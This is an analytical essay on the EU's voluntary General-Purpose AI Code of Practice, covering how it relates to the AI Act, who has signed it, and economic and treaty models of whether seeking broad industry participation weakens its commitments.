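# How selective industry participation shapes negotiated codes for general-purpose AI risk

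## How the EU code for general-purpose AI works and who has signed it

A negotiated code is a set of commitments that a public authority draws up with the firms concerned, and that each firm can choose whether to sign. European authorities have used such codes to deal with car emissions, chemicals, energy use and online disinformation. Since July 2025 the European Union has also had one for general-purpose AI models, called the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products.

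Signing a code is voluntary, so a code rarely covers the whole industry. Some firms stay out, some sign only part of the text and some leave later. These choices can also affect other firms and the regulator. Drafters who want a reluctant firm's signature may soften the text for everybody. A firm that stays out may benefit from the public trust that a code brings to its industry while its competitors pay for the tests and paperwork. And a regulator that learns about an industry mainly from signatories' reports will know least about the firms that stayed out. Researchers and policymakers disagree about how often these things happen and whether a law behind the code prevents them. The EU code has such a law behind it, the AI Act, and the value of signing depends on how the two fit together.

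### How a code differs from a law, a standard and a pledge

The AI Act binds every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, while the code binds only those that sign it. Breaking a commitment in the code is not in itself an offence. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a firm for infringing the act, and a signatory that has broken its commitments has mostly lost its best evidence that it was complying with the act.

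Technical standards also spell out what a law leaves general, but European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request, in committees where national bodies vote. A firm that follows a "harmonised" standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the corresponding legal duties unless they can show otherwise. A code gives no such presumption, but under the act, providers may rely on one to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard comes out.

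A company's own pledge is looser than either. Several AI developers publish policies on how they will test their models and when they would hold one back. Each company can write and change its policy alone, and no authority has to find it adequate. The OECD's entry *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) calls the EU code "a co-regulatory instrument", a term for rules where the state sets the duty and industry helps work out the details.

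### The duties and the ways of meeting them

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, including how the model was trained and tested. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

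In the act, systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where that harm can spread through the many products built on one model. Under the 2024 text, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 additionally requires the model's provider to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

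Article 55 requires the providers it covers to assess systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which tests to run, how often to run them, or what result should stop a release. Codes of practice can supply these details. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, must encourage and facilitate codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office may invite all providers to help draw up a code, and civil society groups, academics and independent experts may support the work. Providers can therefore take part in drafting a code but cannot veto it.

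The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assess whether a completed code adequately covers the duties. The Commission announced the outcome on 1 August 2025, when it recognised the code as an official compliance tool and published the names of the first signatories (MLex, 2025). The duties began to apply the next day.

To sign the code, a provider submits a form signed by someone with authority to bind the firm, such as a senior executive. Providers that sign "signal their intent to adhere", according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). In return, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the firm follows the code, which should reduce paperwork and make enforcement more predictable. The Commission wrote in its questions and answers on signing that the AI Office would assume good faith and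 would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation just after signing as a broken commitment. It gave the cybersecurity measures as an example of work that takes time.

A provider that does not sign has to use what the act calls alternative adequate means of compliance. It must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the firm compares its measures with those in the code and explains the differences. The Commission also warns that such firms may receive more requests for information and for access to their models for testing, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. The code can therefore affect firms that reject it, since they may still end up explaining their measures by comparison with it.

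Firms may also sign only some of the code's chapters, but, as MLex reported in July 2025, they cannot then rely on the chapters they left out to show compliance with the matching parts of the act. A signatory has signed the whole code, a partial signatory only some of it, and an abstainer none of it. But Article 56 allows a provider whose models pose no systemic risk to limit its adherence to the duties in Article 53, and the European Commission describes the safety chapter as optional for such firms. A small company that leaves out that chapter is not a partial signatory in the same sense as a developer of the most advanced models would be, because it has no Article 55 duties to meet.

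These positions can change. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office is to review the code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated version, according to the European Commission. A dissatisfied firm can therefore leave by not signing an updated version, without the publicity of a formal withdrawal.

### What the Commission can do beyond asking for signatures

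As adopted in 2024, Article 56 gave the Commission two stronger instruments. First, it could give a code "general validity" within the Union by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure adopted under powers in the parent law. The AI Act does not define "general validity" closely, but the most natural reading is that an approved code would affect every provider in the EU, so signing would make less difference or none. Second, the Commission could set its own common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if the code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office judged it inadequate.

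The second power gave firms involved in the drafting a reason to want a workable code, since the Commission would otherwise write its own. The drafters finished in July 2025 and the Commission found their work adequate, so neither condition was met. The current wording of Article 56 is worth checking before relying on either power, because a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has since changed the act. Among other changes, it delayed rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

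Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include infringing the act, failing to answer a formal request for information and refusing access to a model for evaluation. When it sets the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider made in a code of practice.

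Article 101 leaves open whether those commitments raise or lower a fine. MLex reported an expectation that signatories would face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, which makes sense for a firm that kept most of its commitments and broke one. But the same wording seems to allow a larger fine for a firm that signed the code and then ignored it, because the firm knew what compliance required and had promised it. Signing therefore carries some risk as well as some protection, and the balance depends on how the Commission uses its discretion. The Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

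### Drafting and content

Work on the text began on 30 September 2024 with an online plenary of nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, industry representatives, civil society groups and academics, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice for AI models*. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They published a first draft in November 2024, a second on 19 December (the date in the European Commission's timeline), and a third in March 2025. The final text was due in May but came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, describes months of negotiations before its release. Over 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the Commission's announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code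 of Practice now available*.

The experts, not the firms, chose the wording of the EU code after several rounds of comment from providers, whose signatures the code would need to be of much use. It was therefore "negotiated" in a looser sense than an agreement between a ministry and a trade association. The code has three chapters, which firms can sign separately.

The transparency chapter is the shortest and contains a single commitment, on documentation. Its main tool is a Model Documentation Form that a provider fills in for each model. The form includes the model's design, release and licence terms, intended uses, training process and data, and the computing power and energy used in training. It also marks which entries are for companies building on the model and which are for the authorities, who receive theirs only on request. The chapter therefore mostly produces documentation that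 the public does not see. Under Article 53, providers must also publish a summary of training content using a separate Commission template, whether or not they sign the code.

The copyright chapter also has one commitment, with five measures. A signatory adopts and maintains a copyright policy. When its crawlers (programs that collect web pages) gather training data, they must not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers, and they must follow machine-readable signals that rightsholders use to reserve their works, such as a website's robots.txt file. The signatory also takes steps to keep its models from reproducing protected works in their output, and names a contact for complaints from rightsholders. This chapter and the transparency chapter serve Article 53, so they concern all providers.

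The Safety and Security chapter is by far the longest, with ten commitments, and is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will manage systemic risk. For each model, it then identifies the risks, analyses them through evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. It must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. It then adds safeguards and security measures, reports to the AI Office on the model, and reports serious incidents after release.

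It can be hard to tell from the text alone how much such a commitment demands. Commitment 8, for example, requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis and a checklist for this one commitment, focusing on its first measure as the one most in need of clarification. Firms that signed in August 2025 therefore did so while the commitment's practical meaning was still partly unclear.

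### Who has signed

The Commission had asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, though it set no deadline. On that day, Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that 26 companies had signed. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic from the United States, along with Mistral AI from France and Aleph Alpha from Germany. Google signed but complained that the act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe.

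xAI, which develops the Grok models, is the only partial signatory on the public record. It signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying the code would hold back innovation. No major Chinese developer signed either. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are missing from both the August 2025 and September 2026 lists of signatories.

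The Commission lists signatories on a public web page that it updates without publishing a history of changes, but four dated copies show how the list has changed. The earliest, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), as exported on 4 August 2025, lists 26 full signatories. The list had grown to 28 by 17 April 2026 and fallen to 21 by 1 August 2026, and the copy of 9 September has the same 21 names. All four copies list xAI separately because it signed only one chapter.

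Eighteen firms appear on the list of signatories throughout: Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow and Writer. The other names on the list changed as follows.

| Firm | 4 August 2025 | 17 April 2026 | 1 August and 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accexible | Listed | Listed | Absent |
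| AI Alignment Solutions | Listed | Listed | Absent |
| Cyber Institute | Listed | Listed | Absent |
| Euc Inovação Portugal | Listed | Listed | Absent |
| Humane Technology | Listed | Listed | Absent |
| Lawise | Listed | Listed | Absent |
| Virtuo Turing | Listed | Listed | Absent |
| Re-AuditIA | Listed | Absent | Absent |
| re-inventa | Absent | Listed | Absent |
| Black Forest Labs | Absent | Listed | Listed |
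| LINAGORA | Absent | Listed | Listed |
| AI Studio Delta | Absent | Absent | Listed |

Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and LINAGORA, a French software company, had probably joined by the start of February 2026. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories at that time, which matches the April list plus xAI. Re-AuditIA and re-inventa may be one firm under two names, but no published statement confirms this.

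Eight names were removed from the signatory list between mid-April and 1 August 2026, the last months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. No published reason has been found for these removals or for the earlier loss of Re-AuditIA. The timing is consistent with firms withdrawing before enforcement began, but equally consistent with the Commission cleaning up its list. The form was open to "potential future" providers as well as existing ones, so some early signatories may never have placed a general-purpose model on the market. Firms may also have closed or changed their names. Without a documented cause, the removals are poor evidence that signatories have been abandoning the code.

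The number of signatories is also a weak guide to coverage, meaning the share of the relevant firms, or of the relevant risk, that they account for. The list shrank by five between August 2025 and September 2026, but every large developer that had signed at the start was still on it. The page also does not show which of the full signatories have Article 55 duties. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers", so for systemic risk, whether one frontier developer is on the list matters more than the departure of eight little-known firms.

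Press coverage up to early December 2026 contains no report of a further signature or withdrawal, which is some reason to think the September list still holds but does not confirm it. The figure of more than 180 signatories that Xinhua reported in July 2026 is for a different voluntary code under the AI Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission names Meta among that code's signatories.

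## The view that seeking signatures weakens the rules

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of caring too much about who would sign the EU code. Their paper, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, appeared on 30 June 2025, ten days before the code's final text. Nemitz had recently retired as a Commission director, and Oueslati was a researcher at the AI governance organisation The Future Society. They argued that some people in the EU had made Big Tech signatures "the currency of the Code's success" because they wanted to look friendly to innovation and calm relations with Washington. Once officials measure success by signatures, a firm can threaten not to sign unless they soften the text.

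On this view, a firm that would sign a strict code can still win concessions by hinting that it might not, because officials can't easily tell a bluff from a real objection. All signatories share the same text, so a concession to one firm also lowers the requirements for firms that were willing to do more. Only firms whose signatures the regulator isn't prepared to lose have this influence, and the least willing of them sets the terms for everyone.

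Some evidence suggests that the Commission badly wanted the signatures. In *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, Jahangir (2025) interviewed Luca Bertuzzi, who covers AI for the news service MLex. Bertuzzi said that opinion in Brussels had turned against technology regulation within a year, and that the Commission was under pressure to show that the AI Act would not hold back innovation. Getting AI companies to sign the code would be the best way to show this. This is a reporter's reading of the politics, but it matches what Nemitz and Oueslati describe, and Bertuzzi was not arguing for a stricter code.

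Meta's refusal fits the argument poorly. The company announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati take this as a sign that signatures had little to do with the code's substance, and they add that US companies used refusal to show support for their government. If so, softer wording would have weakened the code without persuading those companies to sign.

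### Five firms and one code

An invented example shows what a regulator gives up by insisting on every signature. Suppose five firms would gain 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 from signing a code, perhaps through a better reputation or more predictable enforcement. The code demands the same effort from every signatory. This effort is the code's stringency, *s*, measured in the same units as the gains, and a firm signs if its gain is at least *s*.

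| Stringency (*s*) | Firms that sign | Total effort with no law | Total effort if the law requires 3 from every firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 25 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 19 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

With no law behind the code, total effort is the number of signatories times *s*. It peaks at 18, when *s* is 6 and three firms sign. Lowering *s* enough to get a fourth signature reduces the total to 16, and lowering it to 2 to get all five reduces the total to 10. A regulator would accept that loss only if it valued the signatures for some other reason, which Nemitz and Oueslati say had happened.

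Bluffing can also weaken the code here. Suppose the regulator has settled on *s* = 6, and the firm that gains 6 claims that it gains only 4. If the regulator believes the claim and wants to keep that firm, it lowers *s* to 4. Four firms then sign instead of three, but total effort drops from 18 to 16.

The last column shows the results when a law requires 3 units of effort from every firm, whether or not it signs. When a firm stays out, the regulator loses only the difference between *s* and 3, so it can ask for more. The best *s* rises to 8, with two signatories giving 16 and three non-signatories giving 9, for a total of 25. A code set at 2 would be pointless, since signatories would still have to meet the legal requirement of 3.

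The calculation assumes that the law doesn't change each firm's willingness to sign, so it probably understates the law's effect. If a firm also loses 3 units by staying out, it should accept a code up to 3 units stricter than before. The best *s* is then 9, three firms sign, and the total reaches 33. Economists have built fuller models of participation under a threatened law, but even this rough version suggests that a regulator backed by a law has less reason to weaken a code.

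The result also depends on how much the firms differ. If their gains were 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, the regulator would do best to set *s* at 6 and sign up all five, for a total of 30. Seeking every signature lowers the total when the last firm is much less willing than the others. The example counts a unit of effort equally at every firm, which would be wrong if one developer accounted for most of the risk.

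### Breadth and depth in treaties

Scholars of international relations have debated a similar problem for decades, the trade-off between a treaty's breadth (how many countries join) and its depth (how much it asks of them). Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, defined depth as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A code's stringency is likewise the extent to which it requires firms to depart from what they would otherwise have done.

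Researchers had found that countries mostly keep their treaties even when nobody enforces them. Downs and colleagues replied that countries tend to choose treaties that are easy to keep. They compared this to school orchestras that lose most of their rehearsal time but still make few mistakes because they have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, a long list of signatories with a good compliance record might only mean that the code requires little.

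A model of a tariff agreement shows why deep agreements are hard to sustain. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100%, and either can cheat after promising a cut. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. A 5% cut holds if the other side retaliates for two periods. Even permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37%. Deeper agreements therefore need stronger punishment, and countries that won't accept the punishment settle for shallower agreements.

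Downs and colleagues cited the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement on marine pollution, as an example of failure. The countries reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and they provided no enforcement for the few targets that remained. Pollution then increased. Downs and colleagues suggested that a smaller group of more committed countries might set and enforce a higher standard, but said they did not know whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a large community.

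Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used mathematical models to ask how many countries would join a treaty that no outside body can enforce. An undated text on the website of the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through one of them. Each country *i* cuts its own pollution by an amount *qᵢ*, and *Q* is the total cut by all countries. Its net benefit is

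*wQ* − *cqᵢ*²/2

where *w* is the benefit to each country of one unit of total reduction and *c* sets how quickly the cost rises. Every country benefits from the whole reduction but pays only for its own. Acting alone, it cuts by *w/c*. Countries that sign a treaty maximise their joint benefit instead, so if *k* of them sign, each cuts by *kw/c*.

The treaty is stable when no signatory gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. With ten countries, *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.25, the stable treaty has three signatories. Each signatory earns 4,600, while each of the seven outsiders avoids the extra cost and earns 6,200. A fourth country would earn only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would bring 200,000, so the treaty achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

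Other versions of the model allow many more signatories, but mostly when the gains from cooperating are small. In one version, where countries interact repeatedly and can punish cheating, the number that can sustain full cooperation rises from 67 to 102 as the relative gain from cooperating falls by more than half. Barrett (1999) likewise found that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain cooperation among about 200 countries only when the gains are small. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarizes the 1994 prediction as a choice between broad but shallow agreements and deep but narrow ones.

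These models only partly support the dilution argument. Barrett assumes that nobody can compel a country to act, whereas the EU code is backed by the AI Act. Small treaties also achieve little overall in his model, so keeping a code narrow and strict would not be enough there either.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, questioned whether broader membership must mean weaker rules. He showed that this trade-off appears in earlier models because they assume that every member must adopt the same policy. For example, if eleven states ranked from most to least cooperative decide by majority vote, the sixth state's preferred policy wins when all eleven join, but the third state's stricter policy wins when only the first five do. When a treaty can set a different level for each member, a reluctant state can join on easier terms without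 lowering anyone else's level, and the trade-off disappears. The Kyoto Protocol set separate emission levels in this way.

In the five-firm example, separate terms would let every firm sign at its own limit, for a total of 30. The EU code partly follows this idea by having separate chapters and letting signatories set their own risk criteria. Holding two direct competitors to different standards under the same law would be much harder, and each would have a reason to understate what it could manage. Bertuzzi also saw a danger that, if firms could choose among commitments, all the main developers might drop copyright or risk mitigation, leaving that part of the code with no significance.

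The best statistical evidence also goes against a simple trade-off between participation and strong rules. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues studied more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Treaties that offered financial or technical help, or a way to settle disputes, attracted more countries. The researchers concluded that policymakers need not necessarily weaken a treaty to get more members. They acknowledged that the hardest problems may never lead to a treaty, so their sample may leave out the cases where the trade-off is worst.

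If firms behave like countries in this respect, the pressure to weaken a code should fall mainly on its precise requirements. A commitment can keep its heading while a fixed test or deadline is left to each provider's judgement. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that provider discretion and industry involvement in setting standards could dilute the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Oueslati also co-wrote the 2025 essay, so the article is not independent support. Checking whether the text of the EU code did become weaker requires comparing its successive drafts.

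### Is the threat not to sign a strong one?

Nemitz and Oueslati themselves say that staying out of the code hurts companies, since the AI Act still applies to them. They add that US courts might treat a refusal to follow the code as negligence, but this is a prediction, and they cite no case where it has happened. If staying out hurts companies so much, their threats to do so should carry little weight, and it is fair to ask why Nemitz and Oueslati fear them.

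A firm's threat not to sign must work by putting the Commission's reputation at risk. Even if the firm would lose by staying out, its refusal could embarrass the officials who had promised that industry would support the code. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission was making its own threat, in effect telling companies that signing would put them on a list of "good guys" and refusing would put "a target on your back". He doubted that it would follow through, because it had enforced other digital laws mildly. The law therefore weakens the dilution argument only to the extent that firms expect the Commission to enforce it.

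Some defenders of wide participation accept a modest first code because they expect to tighten it later. Barrett found in a later paper that countries will often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty than a "narrow but deep" one if the usual assumption of rationality is relaxed somewhat. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of countries make shallower trade agreements at first, but that this trade-off should be absent from follow-up agreements.

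Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued the opposite in a 1998 paper that Gilligan discusses, saying that agreements that start with few members tend to become deeper than those that start with many. Their 1996 article also gives reasons to doubt that standards rise by themselves. As world trade rules became more demanding, governments also strengthened the system for punishing violations. An international limit on oil discharges from tankers had little success for over two decades, and ships discharged 3 to 30 times the legal amount. Compliance became almost perfect after governments required special ballast tanks in 1978 and ports could detain ships without the right certificate, at a cost of some $20,000 a day.

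The AI Office can tighten the EU code during its regular reviews, but each updated version needs new signatures. If the Commission still depends on reluctant firms, they can again threaten not to sign, and a signatory's public departure would embarrass the Commission more than an initial refusal.

Firms also have a good reason to object to some rules because they know more than anyone else about how their models work. A code that demands tests nobody can run reliably would produce paperwork and little safety. Bertuzzi noted that large companies have "a lot of leverage" in telling regulators what is technically possible. Consulting them was not improper, since the AI Act provides for it.

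Nemitz and Oueslati reply that companies habitually complain and then comply. Google once said it could not handle requests under the EU's right to be forgotten, but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They add that carmakers have often called new emission limits excessive and met them soon afterwards. These examples show that a regulator should ask for evidence, though two cases can't show that firms are usually bluffing, and complying later doesn't mean that the original rule was cheap or well designed. Outside experts can check a firm's explanation of why a test won't work, but they can't check a bare refusal to sign. That is one reason Nemitz and Oueslati objected to the exclusive access to the latest draft that, they say, a few US companies received.

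### Adopting the code without the signatures

Nemitz and Oueslati wanted the Commission to stop depending on signatures. They wrote that it could adopt the code without signatures, possibly in a stricter version, and so make the code's measures the official way of assessing compliance. The Commission would have used the "general validity" power in Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which would have made a threat not to sign much less effective.

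The Commission never used its power to approve codes of practice by a binding act, and it no longer has that power. The AI Omnibus, formally the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted it. According to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), lawmakers considered such approval not strictly necessary because the codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained its power to fine providers.

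The Commission still has a weaker option, which is to set common rules of its own if it finds a code inadequate. The wording arguably allows it to reach that finding after a later assessment. Article 56 says only that the Commission "may" set such rules, and a lack of signatures is not one of the conditions, contrary to Nemitz and Oueslati's claim that it would have to propose alternative rules if Big Tech did not sign. To use the power now, the Commission would first have to find that the code it approved in August 2025 is inadequate. Otherwise, it can bring a firm under the code's own commitments only by persuading the firm to sign, which gives reluctant firms more leverage at the next review than they would have had under the 2024 text.

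## The view that partial participation is enough when a law stands behind the code

Economists who model voluntary pollution agreements often find that a regulator doesn't need every firm to sign. Firms in these models agree to cut pollution because they expect something worse if they refuse, usually a law or a tax. If the threat is strong enough, some firms will cut pollution even while others stay out, and the regulator doesn't have to soften the terms to win over the most reluctant firm. This is the main theoretical reason for thinking that the EU code can work without Meta's signature. But the AI Act only partly meets the models' assumptions about the threat.

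### One firm and a possible law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator that negotiates with one firm, or with a representative of an industry, over how much pollution to cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a cut, but neither side knows whether it will. The firm therefore compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that the law passes. The regulator makes a similar comparison, since holding out for a law may produce nothing. As de Vries (2011) notes in *On Coordination of Abatement*, the model assumes both sides can gain by avoiding legislation.

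Suppose, for illustration, that cutting pollution by *a* units costs the firm *a*² and is worth 20*a* to the public, and that the law would require a cut of 10 units, which costs 100. If the law has a 36% chance of passing, the firm expects to pay 36 without an agreement, so it will accept a voluntary cut of up to 6 units. The regulator counts the firm's costs as well as the public's benefit, so it expects a net gain of 36 from waiting for the law. A voluntary cut of 2 units gives the same gain, so the two sides can settle anywhere between 2 and 6 units. If the chance of a law rises to 64%, the range shifts to between 4 and 8 units.

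Bargaining power determines where in the range the regulator and the firm settle. A regulator that can make a final offer gets the largest cut, and a firm that can do so gets the smallest. With a 36% chance of a law, the smallest cut is 2 units, compared with an average of 3.6 if the regulator waits for the law. The regulator may still accept 2 because the first units are the cheapest to cut. A weak threat can therefore lead to an agreement that reduces pollution by less than the expected reduction from legislation.

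Segerson and Miceli (1997) found in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is only one firm. When a law is more likely, the cut in pollution is generally larger, and it can reach the efficient level if the law is likely enough, though this isn't guaranteed. With several firms, free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

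Firms can also try to change how likely the law is. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the probability of legislation as depending on a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. Agreements that improve welfare still emerge, but a firm in such a contest has an added reason to lobby, because a less likely law also means a less demanding agreement.

Negotiating with several firms raises the same problem that Nemitz and Oueslati saw in the EU code. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) found that the outcome of the negotiation depends essentially on the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control, and called this the "toughest firm principle". A regulator can avoid the problem by setting the target itself and letting firms decide only whether to help meet it.

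### Two firms and a shared target

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied a regulator that does this. Their simplest example has two identical firms, each with a profit of

100 − (10 − *e*)²

where *e* is the firm's emissions. With no policy, each firm emits 10 units and earns $100, and total emissions are 20. The regulator wants to bring the total down to 16. It gives the firms a chance to do this voluntarily and says that, if they fail, it will tax both of them $4 for every unit they emit.

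Under the tax, a firm cuts its emissions to 8 units, because cutting further would cost it more than the $4 per unit it would save in tax. It then earns $96 before tax and pays $32, so it keeps $64. If both firms join the agreement, each also emits 8 units but pays no tax, so it keeps the full $96. If only one joins, the other still emits 10 units, so the firm that joined must cut to 6 units to meet the target, and it earns $84.

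| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

The first number in each cell is Firm 1's profit and the second is Firm 2's. If Firm 2 joins, Firm 1 does better by staying out, because it earns 100 instead of 96. If Firm 2 stays out, Firm 1 does better by joining, because it earns 84 instead of the 64 left after paying the tax. The same is true for Firm 2. In the stable outcome, one firm joins and the other free-rides, though the example doesn't determine which. The firm that joined would rather be the free-rider, but it stays because leaving would trigger the tax.

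The firms still meet the target, because 6 and 10 add up to 16. Free-riding here makes the reduction more expensive without increasing pollution. Each further unit costs more to cut than the last, so one firm pays $16 to cut 4 units, while two firms would pay $8 in total if each cut 2. Total profit is therefore $184, compared with $192 before tax if the regulator had imposed the tax. This comparison leaves out the tax payments because they are a transfer to the government, but they matter to the firms, which prefer sharing $184 to sharing the $128 they would have left after tax.

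A stricter target can make the agreement fail. If the regulator wants total emissions of 12, it needs a tax of $8, which would leave each firm with $36. A firm that joined alone would have to cut its emissions to 2 units and would also earn $36. Because it gains nothing by joining, both firms staying out and paying the tax is now also a stable outcome. The two outcomes in which one firm joins and the other free-rides are still possible.

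### How many firms have to join?

Dawson and Segerson extended the example to an industry with any number of identical firms. They looked for self-enforcing participation, a split between joiners and abstainers in which no single firm gains by switching sides. The joiners must also do at least as well as they would under the tax, or they would give up the agreement. Barrett used the same idea for environmental treaties, but countries in his model benefit directly from each other's pollution cuts, whereas Dawson and Segerson's firms benefit only by avoiding the tax.

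They proved that only one group size both meets the target and is self-enforcing. It is the smallest size at which joining is at least as profitable as paying the tax. In any larger group, one firm could leave and the others would carry on without it. In the smallest group, if one firm leaves, the others would be better off paying the tax, so they abandon the agreement too. Every member therefore knows that leaving would bring in the tax.

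With ten firms and the same profit formula, the numbers come out as follows.

| Cut in total emissions | Threatened tax per unit | Profit after tax | Firms that join | Profit of each joiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4 | $64 | 4 | $75 |
| 40% | $8 | $36 | 5 | $36 |
| 50% | $10 | $25 | 6 | $31 |
| 70% | $14 | $9 | 8 | $23 |

Every firm that stays out earns $100. In the first row, four firms each cut their emissions by half. If one of them left, the other three would earn about $56 each, which is less than the $64 they would keep under the tax. A fifth firm would earn $84 by joining, so it stays out.

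Stricter targets bring in more firms here because the threatened tax rises with the target, which gives firms more to lose if the agreement fails. A regulator with a threat like this therefore has no reason to weaken the target to gain signatures. In the earlier example of five firms deciding whether to sign a code, by contrast, a stricter code brought in fewer firms.

The agreement can still fail. In all four rows, nobody joining is also a stable outcome, since no firm could meet the target alone. Dawson and Segerson expected firms to avoid this outcome because none of them does worse when the agreement succeeds and at least some do better. But each firm would have to trust that enough others will join.

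Differences between firms don't determine who joins either. In one of the paper's examples, one stable result is that only the firm with higher costs joins. A firm's absence from a list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that it would find the commitments especially costly.

Dawson and Segerson also cited a 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, which found a lot of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms when a trade association made the agreement. The survey suggested that this might do little environmental harm but could still threaten the whole agreement. In their model, an agreement can survive some free-riding, but with a fixed target and identical firms, the tax always meets the target at a lower total cost unless every firm joins. They acknowledged leaving out possible advantages of agreements, such as closer cooperation and less political resistance.

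### Rewards for signatories and minimum numbers

A regulator can also offer benefits that only signatories receive. *The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2010) studies how this affects participation. In its model, an agreement lowers firms' expected costs, for example by making stricter regulation less likely or spreading better technology. Firms that don't sign may also receive some of these savings.

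If outsiders get all the same savings and the regulator sets no target for the industry, no firm signs. If signatories keep some of the savings for themselves, signing becomes worthwhile once enough other firms have signed, and then all the remaining firms want to sign too. Brau and Carraro showed that signatories have lower production costs than outsiders only if

*K* > *δ*/(1 − *β*)

where *K* is the number of signatories, *β* is the share of the savings that outsiders also get, and *δ* measures the cost of taking part. If *δ* is 0.8 and outsiders get half the savings, two signatories are enough. If outsiders get nine-tenths, it takes nine. The number needed to make signing profitable may be higher still, because signatories also pay for cutting pollution.

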